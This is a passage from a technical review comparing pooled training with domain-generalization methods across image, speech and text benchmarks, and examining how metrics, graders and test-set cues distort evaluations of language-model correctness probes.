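The two collections of digit images narrow the differences between the methods' averages, because nearly every method in the first column scores about 52% on Colored MNIST and 98% on Rotated MNIST. On the five collections of real images, CORAL averages 64.6% and ERM 63.3%, a gap of 1.3 points, compared with 0.9 across all seven collections. IRM and GroupDRO fall behind ERM mostly on DomainNet, where they score about 34% and ERM scores 41%.

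The choice of network mattered more than the choice of method. With ResNet-18, a smaller image network than the ResNet-50 used in the main experiments, ERM averaged only 58.0% on the same five collections. This helps explain how ERM could average 81.9% across four collections, against 81.6% for the best earlier published result on each, although its accuracy was clearly lower on PACS (85.5% against 87.8%).

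### Why a method needs a rule for choosing its settings

Developers usually choose a model's settings by testing them on held-out data from the target distribution. They have no such data in domain generalization, so they need another rule. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three rules for choosing settings.

Training-domain validation sets aside 20% of each source domain and picks the settings that do best on this pooled sample. It assumes that the new domain resembles the sources. Leave-one-domain-out validation leaves out each source domain in turn, trains a model on the rest, and tests it on the omitted domain. It picks the settings with the best average score, then uses them to retrain on all the sources. This method assumes that the source domains and the new one come from a common population of domains. It requires several training runs for every combination of settings.

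The third rule, oracle selection, uses labelled data from the test domain. The authors do not consider it a valid way to benchmark methods, but it shows roughly what a better selection rule could achieve. They allowed only one evaluation on the test domain per combination of settings, with no early stopping.

IRM's result on Colored MNIST depends almost entirely on the model-selection rule. With oracle selection, IRM reaches 67.7% and ERM 57.8%. With training-domain validation, IRM reaches 52.0% and ERM 51.5%. As in the two-cue example, validation on the source domains favours the unstable cue, here colour. Leave-one-domain-out validation gives 40.3% for IRM, with a standard error of 4.2 points, and 36.7% for ERM, both worse than guessing.

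Two developers could therefore both use IRM and end up with predictors that rely on opposite cues. This is why Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call a method incomplete if it has no selection rule. The rule adds an assumption about how the new domain relates to the old ones, which the training objective alone does not supply.

Comparing methods under different model-selection rules can also make one look better than it is. CORAL with oracle selection beats ERM with training-domain validation by 2.6 points, but the gap shrinks to 0.5 points when both use oracle selection.

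The published abstract states that no algorithm beat ERM by more than one point. That is true under two of the model-selection rules, but under leave-one-domain-out validation CORAL leads ERM by 1.8 points. Much of this lead comes from Terra Incognita, where CORAL scores 46.3% and ERM 41.4%, with standard errors of 1.7 and 1.4 points. DomainBed is good evidence that these methods bring no large, dependable gain on its image collections, but it does not rule out a gain of a point or two. The authors recommend either ERM or CORAL.

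### WILDS and its text datasets

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled ten datasets with shifts from real applications, such as tumour detection in a new hospital, rather than shifts few developers face, such as training only on photographs and then classifying cartoons. All the shifts they chose substantially reduced the performance of ordinary training. The number of domains ranges from five hospitals to about 120,000 families of molecules.

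WILDS compared pooled training (ERM) with CORAL, IRM and GroupDRO, and chose settings using validation domains separate from both the training and the test domains. ERM had the best score on eight of the ten datasets. CORAL did slightly better on wildlife photographs, and GroupDRO did best on online comments. The other methods sometimes did much worse than ERM. On images of cells, IRM's accuracy was 8.2%, compared with 29.9% for ERM.

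Three of the datasets consist of text or code:

| Dataset and task | Domains | Accuracy reported (%) | ERM | CORAL | IRM | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments: is a comment toxic? | 16 demographic groups | worst group | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| Amazon: sentiment of a review | 2,586 reviewers | reviewer at the 10th percentile | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Py150: complete a line of code | 8,421 code repositories | method and class names | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

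The exception, CivilComments, differs from the other two because its test groups all appear in the training data, though some are rare. This suits GroupDRO, which focuses on the worst-performing group. Koh and colleagues attribute the gains from CORAL and IRM to their implementation, which trained the network on rare groups more often, rather than to the invariance penalties. The equivalent problem for a correctness predictor would be a small dataset pooled with a much larger one. A developer can address that within pooled training by capping dataset sizes, as Liu and colleagues did.

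Amazon and Py150 are closer to the problem of a new question dataset because their test sets contain reviewers and repositories absent from training. They also have far more domains than any collection of question datasets. Rosenfeld and colleagues' theorem suggests that IRM needs many domains, but IRM did not match pooling on these two datasets even with thousands of them.

### A harder text benchmark with one source

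*Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) argues that earlier studies of text often used shifts too mild to test robustness properly. Its benchmark, BOSS, covers sentiment analysis, toxicity detection, natural language inference, named entity recognition, and question answering. Each task has one large training dataset and three test datasets from other sources, according to the survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025). For sentiment, a model trains on Amazon reviews and is tested on DynaSent, SST-5 and SemEval. Yuan, Chen and colleagues picked test datasets with low similarity to the training data, according to *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting* (2024), which reuses part of BOSS.

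BOSS has one training dataset per task, so it provides no domain labels for IRM or DANN to use. Researchers cannot use its standard form to compare pooling with methods that need several sources, but they could adapt it by training on three of a task's datasets and testing on the fourth.

BOSS does provide evidence that the model that fits familiar data best may not be the best one elsewhere. Yuan and colleagues found that fine-tuned smaller models did better on familiar data, while large language models given a few examples in the prompt did better on unfamiliar data. *SAFT* (2024) tests a method that fine-tunes only a small share of a network's weights and needs no domain labels. Ordinary fine-tuning was usually best or second best on familiar data, but SAFT beat it on unfamiliar data in all five tasks. This agrees with Li and colleagues' argument that a predictor meant for new domains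 should be simpler.

### Better pooled training and better features

Researchers have also improved pooling itself. SWAD (2021) averages a network's weights over many steps late in training, which tends to find a solution whose loss changes little when the weights change slightly. ERM++ combines weight averaging with other improvements, such as better starting weights and fuller use of the training data. Neither adds a term to the loss that compares domains, so we count both as stronger forms of pooling here. A new method that beats the 2020 version of ERM may not beat these.

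Pretraining can matter even more. Li and colleagues trained linear classifiers on frozen features from DINO, an image network that learned from unlabelled pictures. On Office-Home, pooled training with these features reached 73.6% accuracy, while the best of DomainBed's fourteen methods, each of which retrained a ResNet-50, reached 68.7%. On PACS, the frozen features reached only 74.3%, against 85.5% for DomainBed's ERM. Replacing the larger DINO network with a smaller one lowered accuracy on Terra Incognita from 45.4% to 37.1%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different networks and procedures, but it suggests that changing the features can affect accuracy by more than any gap between DomainBed's training methods.

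Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz similarly hypothesized that a pretrained network's accuracy on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, largely determines how well it does on unseen domains. Their comparison of two network sizes is only weak support for this. Pretraining could raise every method's score without explaining why the methods end up so close together.

Pretraining also complicates the evaluation. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, 2024) recommends starting from self-supervised weights, which are learned without human labels, and testing each trained model on several domains. It warns that information about the test data can leak into the choice of settings even under DomainBed's standard procedure.

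### Gains from meta-learning in speech

The most recent results in favour of domain labels come from detecting fake speech. A detector estimates whether a person or a computer produced a recording, and each method of faking speech is a domain. Between September and November 2026, a group led from the Hong Kong Polytechnic University released three papers that compare meta-learning with pooling. They report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the detector rejects real speech at the same rate as it accepts fake speech.

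All three build on MLDG, the meta-learning method in DomainBed. At each step, MLDG divides the source domains into two groups. It takes a trial step that lowers the loss on the first group, then measures the loss on the second. The actual update uses the gradients from both groups. In *DGS-MLDG*, Qin, Lee and colleagues (2026) noticed that these gradients often conflict, so their method removes the part of the second gradient that opposes the first.

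One study trained detectors of faked recordings on 22 faking methods from three collections and tested them on five unfamiliar sets of recordings. The mean error was 16.2% with pooling, 15.8% with plain MLDG and 15.4% with a modified MLDG. On two test sets from collections used in training, pooling did better, with errors of 0.92% and 8.57% against 1.00% and 10.24%.

The second paper, *Source-Directed Trajectory Perturbation at First-Order Cost for Domain Generalization* (Qin, Lee and Tu, 2026), has better controls. It modifies MLDG by measuring the second loss at a point shifted toward weights that do worse on the first group. Qin, Lee and Tu trained on six faking methods, added a noisy copy of each as a further domain, and trained a pooled baseline on the same recordings. Their method beat this baseline in all eight comparisons (two detectors on four test sets), while plain MLDG lost to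 it in five.

They also ran pooled training with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which seeks weights whose neighbours also have low loss and uses no domain labels. This is a fairer baseline because, like the new method, it perturbs the weights. The new method beat it in six comparisons, tied in one and lost in one. That is promising, but all the runs used a single random seed. The results also vary erratically with the size of the perturbation. For one detector on the In-the-Wild test set, sizes of 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01 gave errors of 6.09%, 8.63% and 7.06%. The pooled baseline without SAM had an error of 7.21% on the same test.

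The third paper, *Conflict-Aware Meta-Learning for Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection* (Qin, Lee and colleagues, 2026), reports the largest gains. Its method uses a running average of the first gradient to decide when the second conflicts with it. For one detector, the mean error on three test sets fell from 4.9% with pooling on the same augmented recordings to 3.1% with the method. In a larger experiment with 22 source domains and a different detector, the method lowered the mean error on six unfamiliar test sets from 14.3% to 12.9%. Pooling still had a lower error on ASVspoof 5, a test set from one of the training collections.

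The pooled baselines probably did not get equal tuning. The September paper used validation data to choose two meta-learning settings. The November paper compared three values for each of those settings and several rates for the running average. Neither paper describes a matching search for the pooled detector, and the November paper used a batch size of 20 for pooling and 12 or 14 for meta-learning. The October paper comes closest to an equal comparison because it kept most settings fixed and used the same rule to choose the perturbation size for its own method and for SAM.

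Results for the same method also vary between papers. The October and November papers both trained plain MLDG with the same type of detector on the same original collection. On the Fake-or-Real test set, MLDG's error was 8.48% in the October paper and 5.81% in the November paper. That difference is larger than most of the reported gains, and the November paper acknowledges that more random seeds are needed.

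In a supporting experiment meant to show that meta-learning needs real differences between its two groups, Qin and colleagues trained one model on six faking methods from the ASVspoof 5 collection. For a second model, they replaced three of these with methods from ASVspoof 2019. On a validation set from ASVspoof 2019, the first model was 67% accurate and the second 95%. The second model may have done better because it had trained on recordings from the same collection as the validation set, which would probably have helped pooled training too.

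### Do the benchmarks contain the right kind of shift?

Pooling may do well on these benchmarks because few of them contain the kind of shift that makes it fail. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note in their preprint that in every DomainBed collection except Colored MNIST, the domain changes what the images look like but probably not which label belongs to which image. Zhu and colleagues' result implies that pooling may be enough in such cases. An invariance penalty has little to remove there and can at best be expected to match pooling.

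Across many models, higher accuracy on familiar domains goes with higher accuracy on unfamiliar ones, a pattern researchers call "accuracy on the line." A benchmark that shows this pattern provides little evidence about whether removing unstable cues would help. If relying on those cues lowered accuracy on new domains, the pattern should break down, as it does in the two-cue example, where the better predictor on the sources is much worse on the new domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz saw signs of the pattern, since the larger network that improved performance on familiar images also improved it on unfamiliar ones.

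The main reply, which is only partly convincing, is that WILDS uses shifts developers actually face, and the methods rarely helped there either. If shifts like the one in Colored MNIST are uncommon in practice, a benchmark with few of them is realistic. However, Koh and colleagues selected datasets on which ordinary training lost accuracy, and that loss can come from unfamiliar inputs as well as from cues that reverse. The results therefore show that CORAL, IRM and GroupDRO are poor default choices for the kinds of shift in WILDS, but not that they would fail where a strong cue reverses.

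On Colored MNIST, where the link between colour and label reverses in the test domain, IRM has an advantage over pooled training, but only if the developer can set its penalty using labelled data from that domain. A developer with such data could add it to the pool instead. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz make a similar point when they say that the easiest way to classify cartoons is to label a few. For IRM to be useful in practice, a developer would need either to know from another source that a cue is unreliable or to have a selection rule that detects this without labels from the new domain.

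### What carries over to probes

The case for a well-tuned pooled baseline also applies to correctness probes, which are much easier to tune than image networks. Logistic regression on stored hidden states trains quickly, and its loss has no poor local minima. A developer can try hundreds of penalty strengths instead of DomainBed's 20 random hyperparameter combinations, which removes much of the noise that makes small differences in DomainBed hard to interpret.

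The evidence on how to select models is mixed, but for a probe it favours validating on whole held-out datasets. In DomainBed, validating on the source domains worked better than validating on held-out domains. Koh and colleagues found that validating on unseen domains worked as well or better, and suggest that the larger number of domains in WILDS may be one reason. Li and colleagues found the same for their probe-like classifiers, and attribute DomainBed's opposite result to noisy tuning. In their experiments, the penalty strength with the best average performance on unseen domains was also close to optimal for the worst-performing domain, so one search could tune for both.

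Other ways of improving the pooled baseline for images have no direct equivalent for a classifier trained on hidden states. Developers cannot crop or recolour hidden states as they can photographs. Weight averaging does little for logistic regression with a weight penalty, because the loss has a single minimum and training can run until it reaches it. The nearest equivalent to using a better image network is choosing a better layer or token.

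The gains in speech may not carry over to probes either. Those detectors were built by retraining a speech network with 300 million weights. In the November paper, the gradients from the two groups of domains conflicted most often in that network's upper layers. Training a probe leaves the language model's layers fixed, so a method that resolves conflicts in those layers can't help there. The same method could still change the probe's own weights, but none of the three papers tests a small classifier on frozen features.

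Correctness prediction differs most from DomainBed's image benchmarks in its labels. Whether an answer is correct depends on both the question and the language model's abilities, so the relationship between a probe's inputs and the label may change across domains (posterior drift). Apart from Colored MNIST, DomainBed's image datasets barely test for this.

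## How the choice of metric and test data can decide the comparison

How an experiment scores pooled training and a domain-generalization method can favour either one. Question datasets differ widely in how often a language model is right, and test data may contain cues that reveal wrong answers but carry no information about what the model knows. Most of the papers that document these problems study "hallucination detectors", which are correctness predictors or simpler scores that serve the same purpose, such as the probability a language model assigned to its own answer.

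### Scoring several datasets together

Suppose a language model gets 90 of 100 trivia questions and 30 of 100 mathematics problems right. A predictor that uses only the dataset a question came from gives every trivia answer a score of 0.9 and every mathematics answer 0.3. AUROC counts a tied pair as half right, and every pair within a dataset is tied, so the predictor's AUROC is 0.5 on each dataset.

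Merging the two test sets gives 120 correct answers and 80 wrong ones, which makes 9,600 pairs:

| Correct answer from | Wrong answer from | Pairs | Credit per pair | Total credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | Mathematics | 90 × 70 = 6,300 | 1 | 6,300 |
| Trivia | Trivia | 90 × 10 = 900 | 0.5 | 450 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 30 × 70 = 2,100 | 0.5 | 1,050 |
| Mathematics | Trivia | 30 × 10 = 300 | 0 | 0 |

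The combined AUROC is 7,800/9,600, or about 0.81, for a predictor that can't tell a right answer from a wrong one in either dataset.

The combined score can also rank the worse of two useful predictors higher. Suppose pooled training produces a predictor that has an AUROC of 0.70 within each dataset and scores every trivia answer above every mathematics answer. Its combined AUROC is (0.70 × 3,000 + 6,300)/9,600, or 0.875. A second method removes the information about the dataset and reaches 0.75 within each. Its scores for correct answers have the same distribution in both datasets, and so do its scores for wrong answers, so its combined AUROC is also 0.75. The second method is better at finding errors in both trivia and mathematics, but its combined AUROC is much lower.

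Recognizing the dataset helps if the developer's users will ask exactly this mix of questions, because withholding all the mathematics answers then raises the share of correct answers among those shown from 60% to 90%. But recognizing the dataset doesn't help her rank answers within a new one, so a test of transfer has to compute AUROC within each held-out domain and then average.

Real datasets can differ even more than those in the example. In *HalluScan*, Cherif (2026) had four small language models answer 50 questions from each of three datasets. The models got 2.5% of the answers wrong on ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science), 74% on Natural Questions and 93% on TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. With those error rates, a predictor that used only the dataset's identity would have an AUROC of about 0.91 on the three datasets combined. The best of the six detectors Cherif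 tested scored 0.69.

The averaging method also changed which detector did better. On all 600 answers together, asking the model to rate its own confidence had an AUROC of 0.688, and measuring agreement among five sampled answers had 0.638. When Cherif instead averaged the AUROCs for each model and dataset, agreement scored higher, 0.686 to 0.627, though the difference was within the margin of error. Averaging also relies on separate scores, which mean little when a held-out domain has too few right or wrong answers. On ARC-Challenge, one model made all five errors, so AUROC was undefined for the other three.

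In medicine, the same effect has made a worse model look better. Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues (2023), in *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*, trained a cancer detector on American and British breast scans. Cancer was present in 0.9% of the American screening exams in the test set and 31.4% of the British ones. The detector's AUROC was 0.838 on the American exams and 0.892 on the British, but 0.945 on both together. They then trained it on data in which each country contributed the same number of cancers and the same number of healthy scans. Its AUROC rose to 0.861 on the American exams and 0.918 on the British, but fell to 0.920 on both together.

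Combining datasets can also hide a signal that works on each one separately. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (Yeats, Buckheit et al., 2025) tested simple statistics of a model's internal state on made-up wrong answers to multiplication, history and word-counting questions. One statistic, based on how much each token attends to itself, had AUROCs of 0.86, 0.75 and 0.65 on the three kinds of question but only 0.60 on all three together. Its typical values differed more between subjects than between right and wrong answers.

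Yeats and colleagues fixed this by comparing each answer with altered copies of itself, such as the same sentence with a number increased by one. For the smallest errors, this raised the combined AUROC of that statistic from 0.55 to 0.89, and raised two others to 0.96. Before this change, no statistic had scored above 0.88 on any single subject at that error size, so the comparison probably improved the ranking within subjects as well as aligning scores across them.

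*The Detectability Gap* (2026) shows that when a single dataset has two kinds of wrong answer, its AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for each kind, weighted by how common each kind is. For example, suppose a predictor has an AUROC of 0.9 on invented names and 0.6 on arithmetic slips. Its overall AUROC would be 0.84 if 80% of the errors were invented names, but 0.66 if 20% were. A fall in AUROC on a new dataset may therefore mean only that its errors are harder to detect, so the useful comparison is between two methods on the same held-out answers.

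### Cues in the questions

When the test set covers the same subjects as the training set, a predictor can raise its score by learning which subjects the language model is bad at. To measure how well a predictor can do with this alone, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, trained a classifier to predict whether LLaMA-3-8B would answer correctly. Its only input was an encoding of the question from a separate text model with 22.7 million parameters, so it had no access to LLaMA's hidden states.

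On ParaRel, a dataset of factual questions, the question-only classifier had an AUROC of 0.826, close to the 0.888 of a probe on LLaMA's hidden states. When Seo and colleagues split the data so that no subject appeared in both training and testing, the classifier fell to 0.576 and the probe to 0.703. The probe's lead roughly doubled, from 0.062 to 0.127, which suggests that the probe had learned something about LLaMA's knowledge as well as about the subjects. But on Explain, a dataset of longer answers, the same change cut the probe's lead from 0.153 to 0.067.

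The new split also changed which predictor scored best on ParaRel. A much simpler predictor, the probability LLaMA gave its answer when told to answer in one word, had scored 0.692, far below the probe. With unseen subjects it scored 0.731 and the probe 0.703. A researcher who split ParaRel at random would have recommended the probe for unseen subjects, even though the simpler predictor did better on them.

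### PARALLAX

Cues in the answers can be even stronger. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detectors on six collections of answers. In four of these, the prompt contains both a correct answer and a false one. In the other two, RAGTruth and HaluBench, according to the paper, a language model wrote the answers freely and people or another model graded them afterwards.

A control baseline ignored the language model and compared only the wording of the false answer with that of the reference answer. It had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, one of the four collections with answers in the prompt. It couldn't work as a real predictor because it needs the reference answer, but its score shows how well a detector could do on HaluEval from wording alone.

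These are the results for Llama-3.3-70B. DRIFT is Hussain and Kantarcioglu's probe, a logistic regression on the differences between hidden states at four layers. Their version of SAPLMA is a logistic regression on the hidden state at one layer. SelfCheckGPT checks an answer against ten others the model generates for the same question.

| Collection | Answers in the prompt? | Wording baseline | SAPLMA | DRIFT | SelfCheckGPT |
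|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | yes | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.43 |
| MedHallu | yes | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Legal | yes | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| TruthfulQA | yes | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| RAGTruth | no | not applicable | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| HaluBench | no | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

DRIFT does far better than SAPLMA on HaluEval, but the two tie on HaluBench. DRIFT's AUROC on the HaluEval questions fell from 0.96 to 0.62 when Hussain and Kantarcioglu had the model write its own answers.

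They conclude that SAPLMA and DRIFT are the only consistently reliable probes. Both performed well on HaluBench and TruthfulQA, as did a version of DRIFT that uses the hidden states themselves instead of the differences between them. Thirteen of the 22 detectors did not reach 0.70 on any collection. The study covers 12 language models but tested all 22 detectors only on Llama-3.3-70B. On the other 11 models, it tested only these three probes and SelfCheckGPT, using TruthfulQA and HaluBench. Across all 12 models, SAPLMA and DRIFT both averaged 0.88 on HaluBench. On TruthfulQA, SAPLMA averaged 0.71 and DRIFT averaged 0.67. SelfCheckGPT averaged 0.56 on HaluBench and 0.54 on TruthfulQA.

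The case for SAPLMA and DRIFT is weaker than the conclusion suggests. On TruthfulQA, DRIFT beat the wording baseline by only 0.04, less than the 0.05 that Hussain and Kantarcioglu require. They report a single AUROC for HaluBench, which covers several subjects, so a probe could have scored higher by recognizing the subject. Other detectors also did well on HaluBench, including one that scored 0.97.

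The paper's figures also conflict. The text says every detector scores between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but the main results include scores of 0.78 and 0.39. The text puts the wording baseline near 0.50 on HaluBench, but the results show 0.77. DRIFT scores 0.55 on MedHallu in one table and 0.89 in another. These conflicts make the exact ranking of the detectors unreliable, though the finding that wording can produce near-perfect scores on HaluEval is solid.

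Hussain and Kantarcioglu also trained DRIFT on each collection and tested it on the other five. The 30 results average 0.50, which is chance, and range from 0.31 to 0.73. Because each probe was trained on a single collection, these results measure how badly the signal transfers without domain-generalization methods or pooled training.

### Answer length and the grader

The correctness labels can favour some predictors. Many studies grade answers with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap between an answer and a reference, and count answers that score below some threshold as wrong. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" scores 1, but "The capital of France is Paris" scores 0.29 because five of its six words aren't in the reference. With the common threshold of 0.3, this correct answer counts as wrong. Any predictor that rates long answers as less likely to be correct will then seem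 to detect errors.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) compared seven ways of grading answers across four datasets, four language models and eight kinds of predictor. The ranking of the predictors depended on the grader. Answer length alone was competitive with the other predictors when the grader measured word overlap or text similarity, but came last when another language model judged the answers. Language-model judges also agreed most closely with human grades on a sample of 450 answers.

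*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports a similar effect. On Natural Questions, a score based on the probability Mistral 7B gave its answer had an AUROC of 0.85 with ROUGE-L labels and 0.58 with labels from a language-model judge. But in this study, length was still useful with the judge's labels. The average length of ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.71 for Mistral, higher than most of the more elaborate detectors. Length may therefore be a real sign of error for some models and datasets but not others.

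Santilli and colleagues prove that a grader's mistakes distort the ranking of predictors when they correlate with the predictors' scores. Independent mistakes only pull every AUROC toward 0.5. Let $a$ be the share of answers marked correct that really are correct, and $b$ the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. If the mistakes are independent of the scores, then

$$\text{measured AUROC}-0.5=(a+b-1)(\text{true AUROC}-0.5).$$

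This shrinkage affects all predictors on a dataset alike, but its size depends on the base rate of correct answers. Suppose a grader mislabels 10% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and a predictor's true AUROC is 0.80 on every dataset. Its measured AUROC would be 0.72 on a dataset with a 30% base rate and 0.65 on one with a 90% base rate, where half the answers marked wrong are really correct. The predictor would seem to transfer poorly even though only the labels had become less reliable.

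Domain labels do little to correct for a biased grader. If the grader marks long answers wrong in every source dataset, length predicts the label in all of them. An invariance penalty then doesn't discourage the predictor from using length, so the developer has to fix the grading first.

### What a fair comparison needs

A study that compares pooling with a method that uses domain labels should meet these conditions:

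- Both methods use the same hidden states, graded answers and classifier. If one method balances the datasets or caps their size, pooling should do so too, since Tsue and colleagues improved their detector just by balancing.
- Both get equal tuning, including a search over the penalty on large weights for the pooled probe.
- No choice depends on labels from the held-out domain, since the selection rule alone decided whether IRM beat pooling on Colored MNIST. This covers the layer, the token and even the direction of the score. Cherif reversed three of the six detectors after finding that they gave correct answers higher error scores, which a developer facing a new dataset couldn't know to do.
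- Several domains take a turn as the held-out one, and the study reports the difference between the methods on each. If two methods were equally good, one would still win on all of three held-out domains a quarter of the time, but on all of six only about 3% of the time (treating the results as independent).
- The study repeats the experiment with several random seeds. Logistic regression gives the same answer every time on the same data, so for a probe the seed should change which answers go into training and testing.
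- It measures calibration as well as ranking within each held-out domain, because matching features across datasets with different base rates can preserve the ranking while ruining the probabilities.

*Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) meets some of these conditions. It samples equal numbers of right and wrong answers from each dataset and repeats every experiment with five seeds. With balanced test sets, a predictor that uses only the dataset's identity gets a combined AUROC of 0.5. But balancing also removes the differences in base rate that make calibration hard, so a study of calibration needs test answers in their natural proportions.

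Cherif measured calibration by sorting predictions into ten bins and averaging the gap between the predicted and actual error rates. The best-calibrated detector had an average gap of 0.08 but ranked answers barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.53. The detector with the highest combined AUROC had an average gap of 0.39. A predictor that gave every answer the dataset's true error rate would have a gap of zero and an AUROC of 0.5, so a low gap doesn't show that a detector can distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

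Threshold-based scores are even more sensitive to base rates. Cherif chose thresholds on one dataset and tested them on another using the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged answers that are wrong with the share of wrong answers that are flagged. Thresholds chosen on Natural Questions scored 0.85 on TruthfulQA and 0.06 on ARC-Challenge. Flagging every answer would have scored 0.96 and 0.05, so these scores mostly measure how often the language models were wrong.

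## Tests of training methods that use domain labels

The most direct test comes from CHORD, which Deng and colleagues built to predict correctness for language models it had not been trained on. They trained the same network once with meta-learning and once on pooled data, and the meta-learning version ranked answers much better. Their domains are language models, though, whereas a developer with trivia and mathematics datasets usually has one language model and many kinds of question.

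### Holding out a family of language models

Deng and colleagues used eight language models (three Llama, three Qwen and two Ministral). Each model answered the same questions from seven benchmarks: TruthfulQA, HaluEval, TriviaQA, GSM8K, CoQA (questions about a story), MBPP (short Python programs) and xLAM (choosing a software tool and filling in its inputs). GPT-4o graded the answers. The models wrote their own answers, so these answers don't have the wording cues found in HaluEval's ready-made false ones.

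Each test held out one model family, so a predictor tested on answers from Llama-3.1-8B had trained on answers from three Qwen and two Ministral models. No test question appeared in training, but the training and test questions came from the same seven benchmarks, so the predictor had already seen questions of the same kinds.

These models have hidden states of different sizes, so Deng and colleagues spread each state across a longer vector and filled the gaps with zeros. CHORD takes the hidden states of three late answer tokens at three middle layers and cuts each state into 64 blocks. An attention network uses the blocks' positions and their similarity to one another to condense all 576 blocks into 256 features. A small classifier then computes the probability that the answer is correct from these features.

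### Feature-Critic step by step

CHORD trains with Feature-Critic, a method in which a second small network, the critic, supplies an extra loss. For each source model, the critic takes the features of a batch of answers, without the correctness labels, and outputs one non-negative number.

Write $\psi$ for the weights that produce the features, $L$ for the ordinary logistic loss, and $H$ for the critic's output averaged over the source models in use. Each round of training has five steps:

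1. Set aside one source model at random. Draw 32 of its answers and 32 from each of the other source models.
2. Starting from the current $\psi$, take two separate trial steps using the other models' answers:

$$\psi_{\text{plain}}=\psi-\alpha\nabla L,\qquad \psi_{\text{critic}}=\psi-\alpha\nabla(L+0.1\,H).$$

3. Measure the ordinary loss $L_{\text{out}}$ of both versions on the model set aside, and compute

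$$\tanh\left(L_{\text{out}}(\psi_{\text{critic}})-L_{\text{out}}(\psi_{\text{plain}})\right).$$

4. Adjust the critic's weights to make this quantity smaller.
5. Discard both trial steps and update the real network on the other models' answers. The features train on $L+0.1H$ and the final classifier on $L$ alone.

Suppose the loss on the held-out model is 0.60 after the plain step and 0.58 after the step that uses the critic. The quantity in step 3 is then about −0.02, and step 4 changes the critic to make it more negative. The tanh function limits the influence of any one unusual batch.

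During these rounds, the answers from the held-out model affect the network only through the critic, whereas in MLDG the gradient from the held-out group goes directly into the update. Deng and colleagues leave the critic out for the first 5% of training. For the last 10%, they freeze it and train on all the source models together. They then discard the critic, so the finished predictor is no larger than one trained by pooling.

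Feature-Critic's simulated test during training is easier than the real test because it sets aside one model instead of a whole model family. When it sets aside Qwen3-8B, for instance, Qwen3-14B is still among the models used for the trial steps.

### Results with and without meta-learning

These AUROCs are averages over the seven benchmarks. InterrogateLLM, the strongest existing detector in the study, needs no training. It has the language model reconstruct the question from the answer and measures how close the reconstruction is to the original.

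| Held-out model | InterrogateLLM | CHORD, pooled training | CHORD, meta-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.707 | 0.714 | 0.794 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.716 | 0.733 | 0.806 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.737 | 0.763 | 0.830 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.709 | 0.717 | 0.803 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.715 | 0.728 | 0.808 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.717 | 0.726 | 0.809 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.709 | 0.718 | 0.788 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.711 | 0.716 | 0.796 |
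| Average | 0.715 | 0.727 | 0.804 |

Meta-learning improved AUROC by between 0.067 and 0.087 on all eight models. For each model, it did better on every type of task (question answering, mathematics, code and tool use). Without meta-learning, CHORD barely beat InterrogateLLM on average and did worse on code (0.671 against 0.694).

The method of Deng and colleagues also depends on the attention that relates the blocks to one another. When they removed this attention but kept meta-learning, average AUROC fell to 0.708. They didn't test a version with neither component, so we can't tell from their ablation whether meta-learning would help a simpler predictor such as SAPLMA or logistic regression.

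The table is also weaker evidence than eight separate wins would be, because models in the same family share the same training sources, leaving only three held-out domains. The size of the gains is more persuasive than their number, but the ablation has no error bars to show how much the results would vary if the networks were retrained.

With meta-learning, all eight AUROCs on the code dataset MBPP lie between 0.721 and 0.761, closer together than independent samples usually would be. MBPP has fewer than 1,000 usable problems and the test set is a tenth of them, so each AUROC comes from fewer than 100 answers and should have a sampling error of about 0.05 or more. The models answered the same problems, which may explain part of the narrow range, but the range is still another reason to want repeated runs.

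Tuning may also have favoured meta-learning. Deng and colleagues chose the number of tokens, layers and blocks by training the full system, which includes meta-learning, on two families and testing it on the third, as in the main experiment. Because these choices used labels from held-out families, they could have inflated the scores of both versions, but they suited the version with meta-learning best. The effect is probably modest, because performance changed little near the chosen values.

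Batch composition could matter more. Feature-Critic draws equally from every source model and balances right and wrong answers where possible, while Deng and colleagues describe the ablated version only as standard ERM. If the ablated version's batches were not balanced in the same way, some of the gain may come from balancing rather than meta-learning. The critic's extra loss might also act partly as a general regularizer, as Li and colleagues' analysis would suggest. A pooled baseline with a properly tuned penalty on large weights would test that explanation.

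In another experiment, which is closer to the developer's problem, Deng and colleagues kept the language model fixed, trained on six benchmarks and tested on the seventh. CHORD reached an average AUROC of 0.780, compared with 0.715 for InterrogateLLM and between 0.637 and 0.680 for SAPLMA and the other trained detectors. But CHORD's network also differs from the other detectors, and Deng and colleagues tested CHORD without meta-learning only on held-out families of language models, so we can't tell how much of its lead on a new question dataset comes from meta-learning and how much from its network.

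### Pooled records from eight language models

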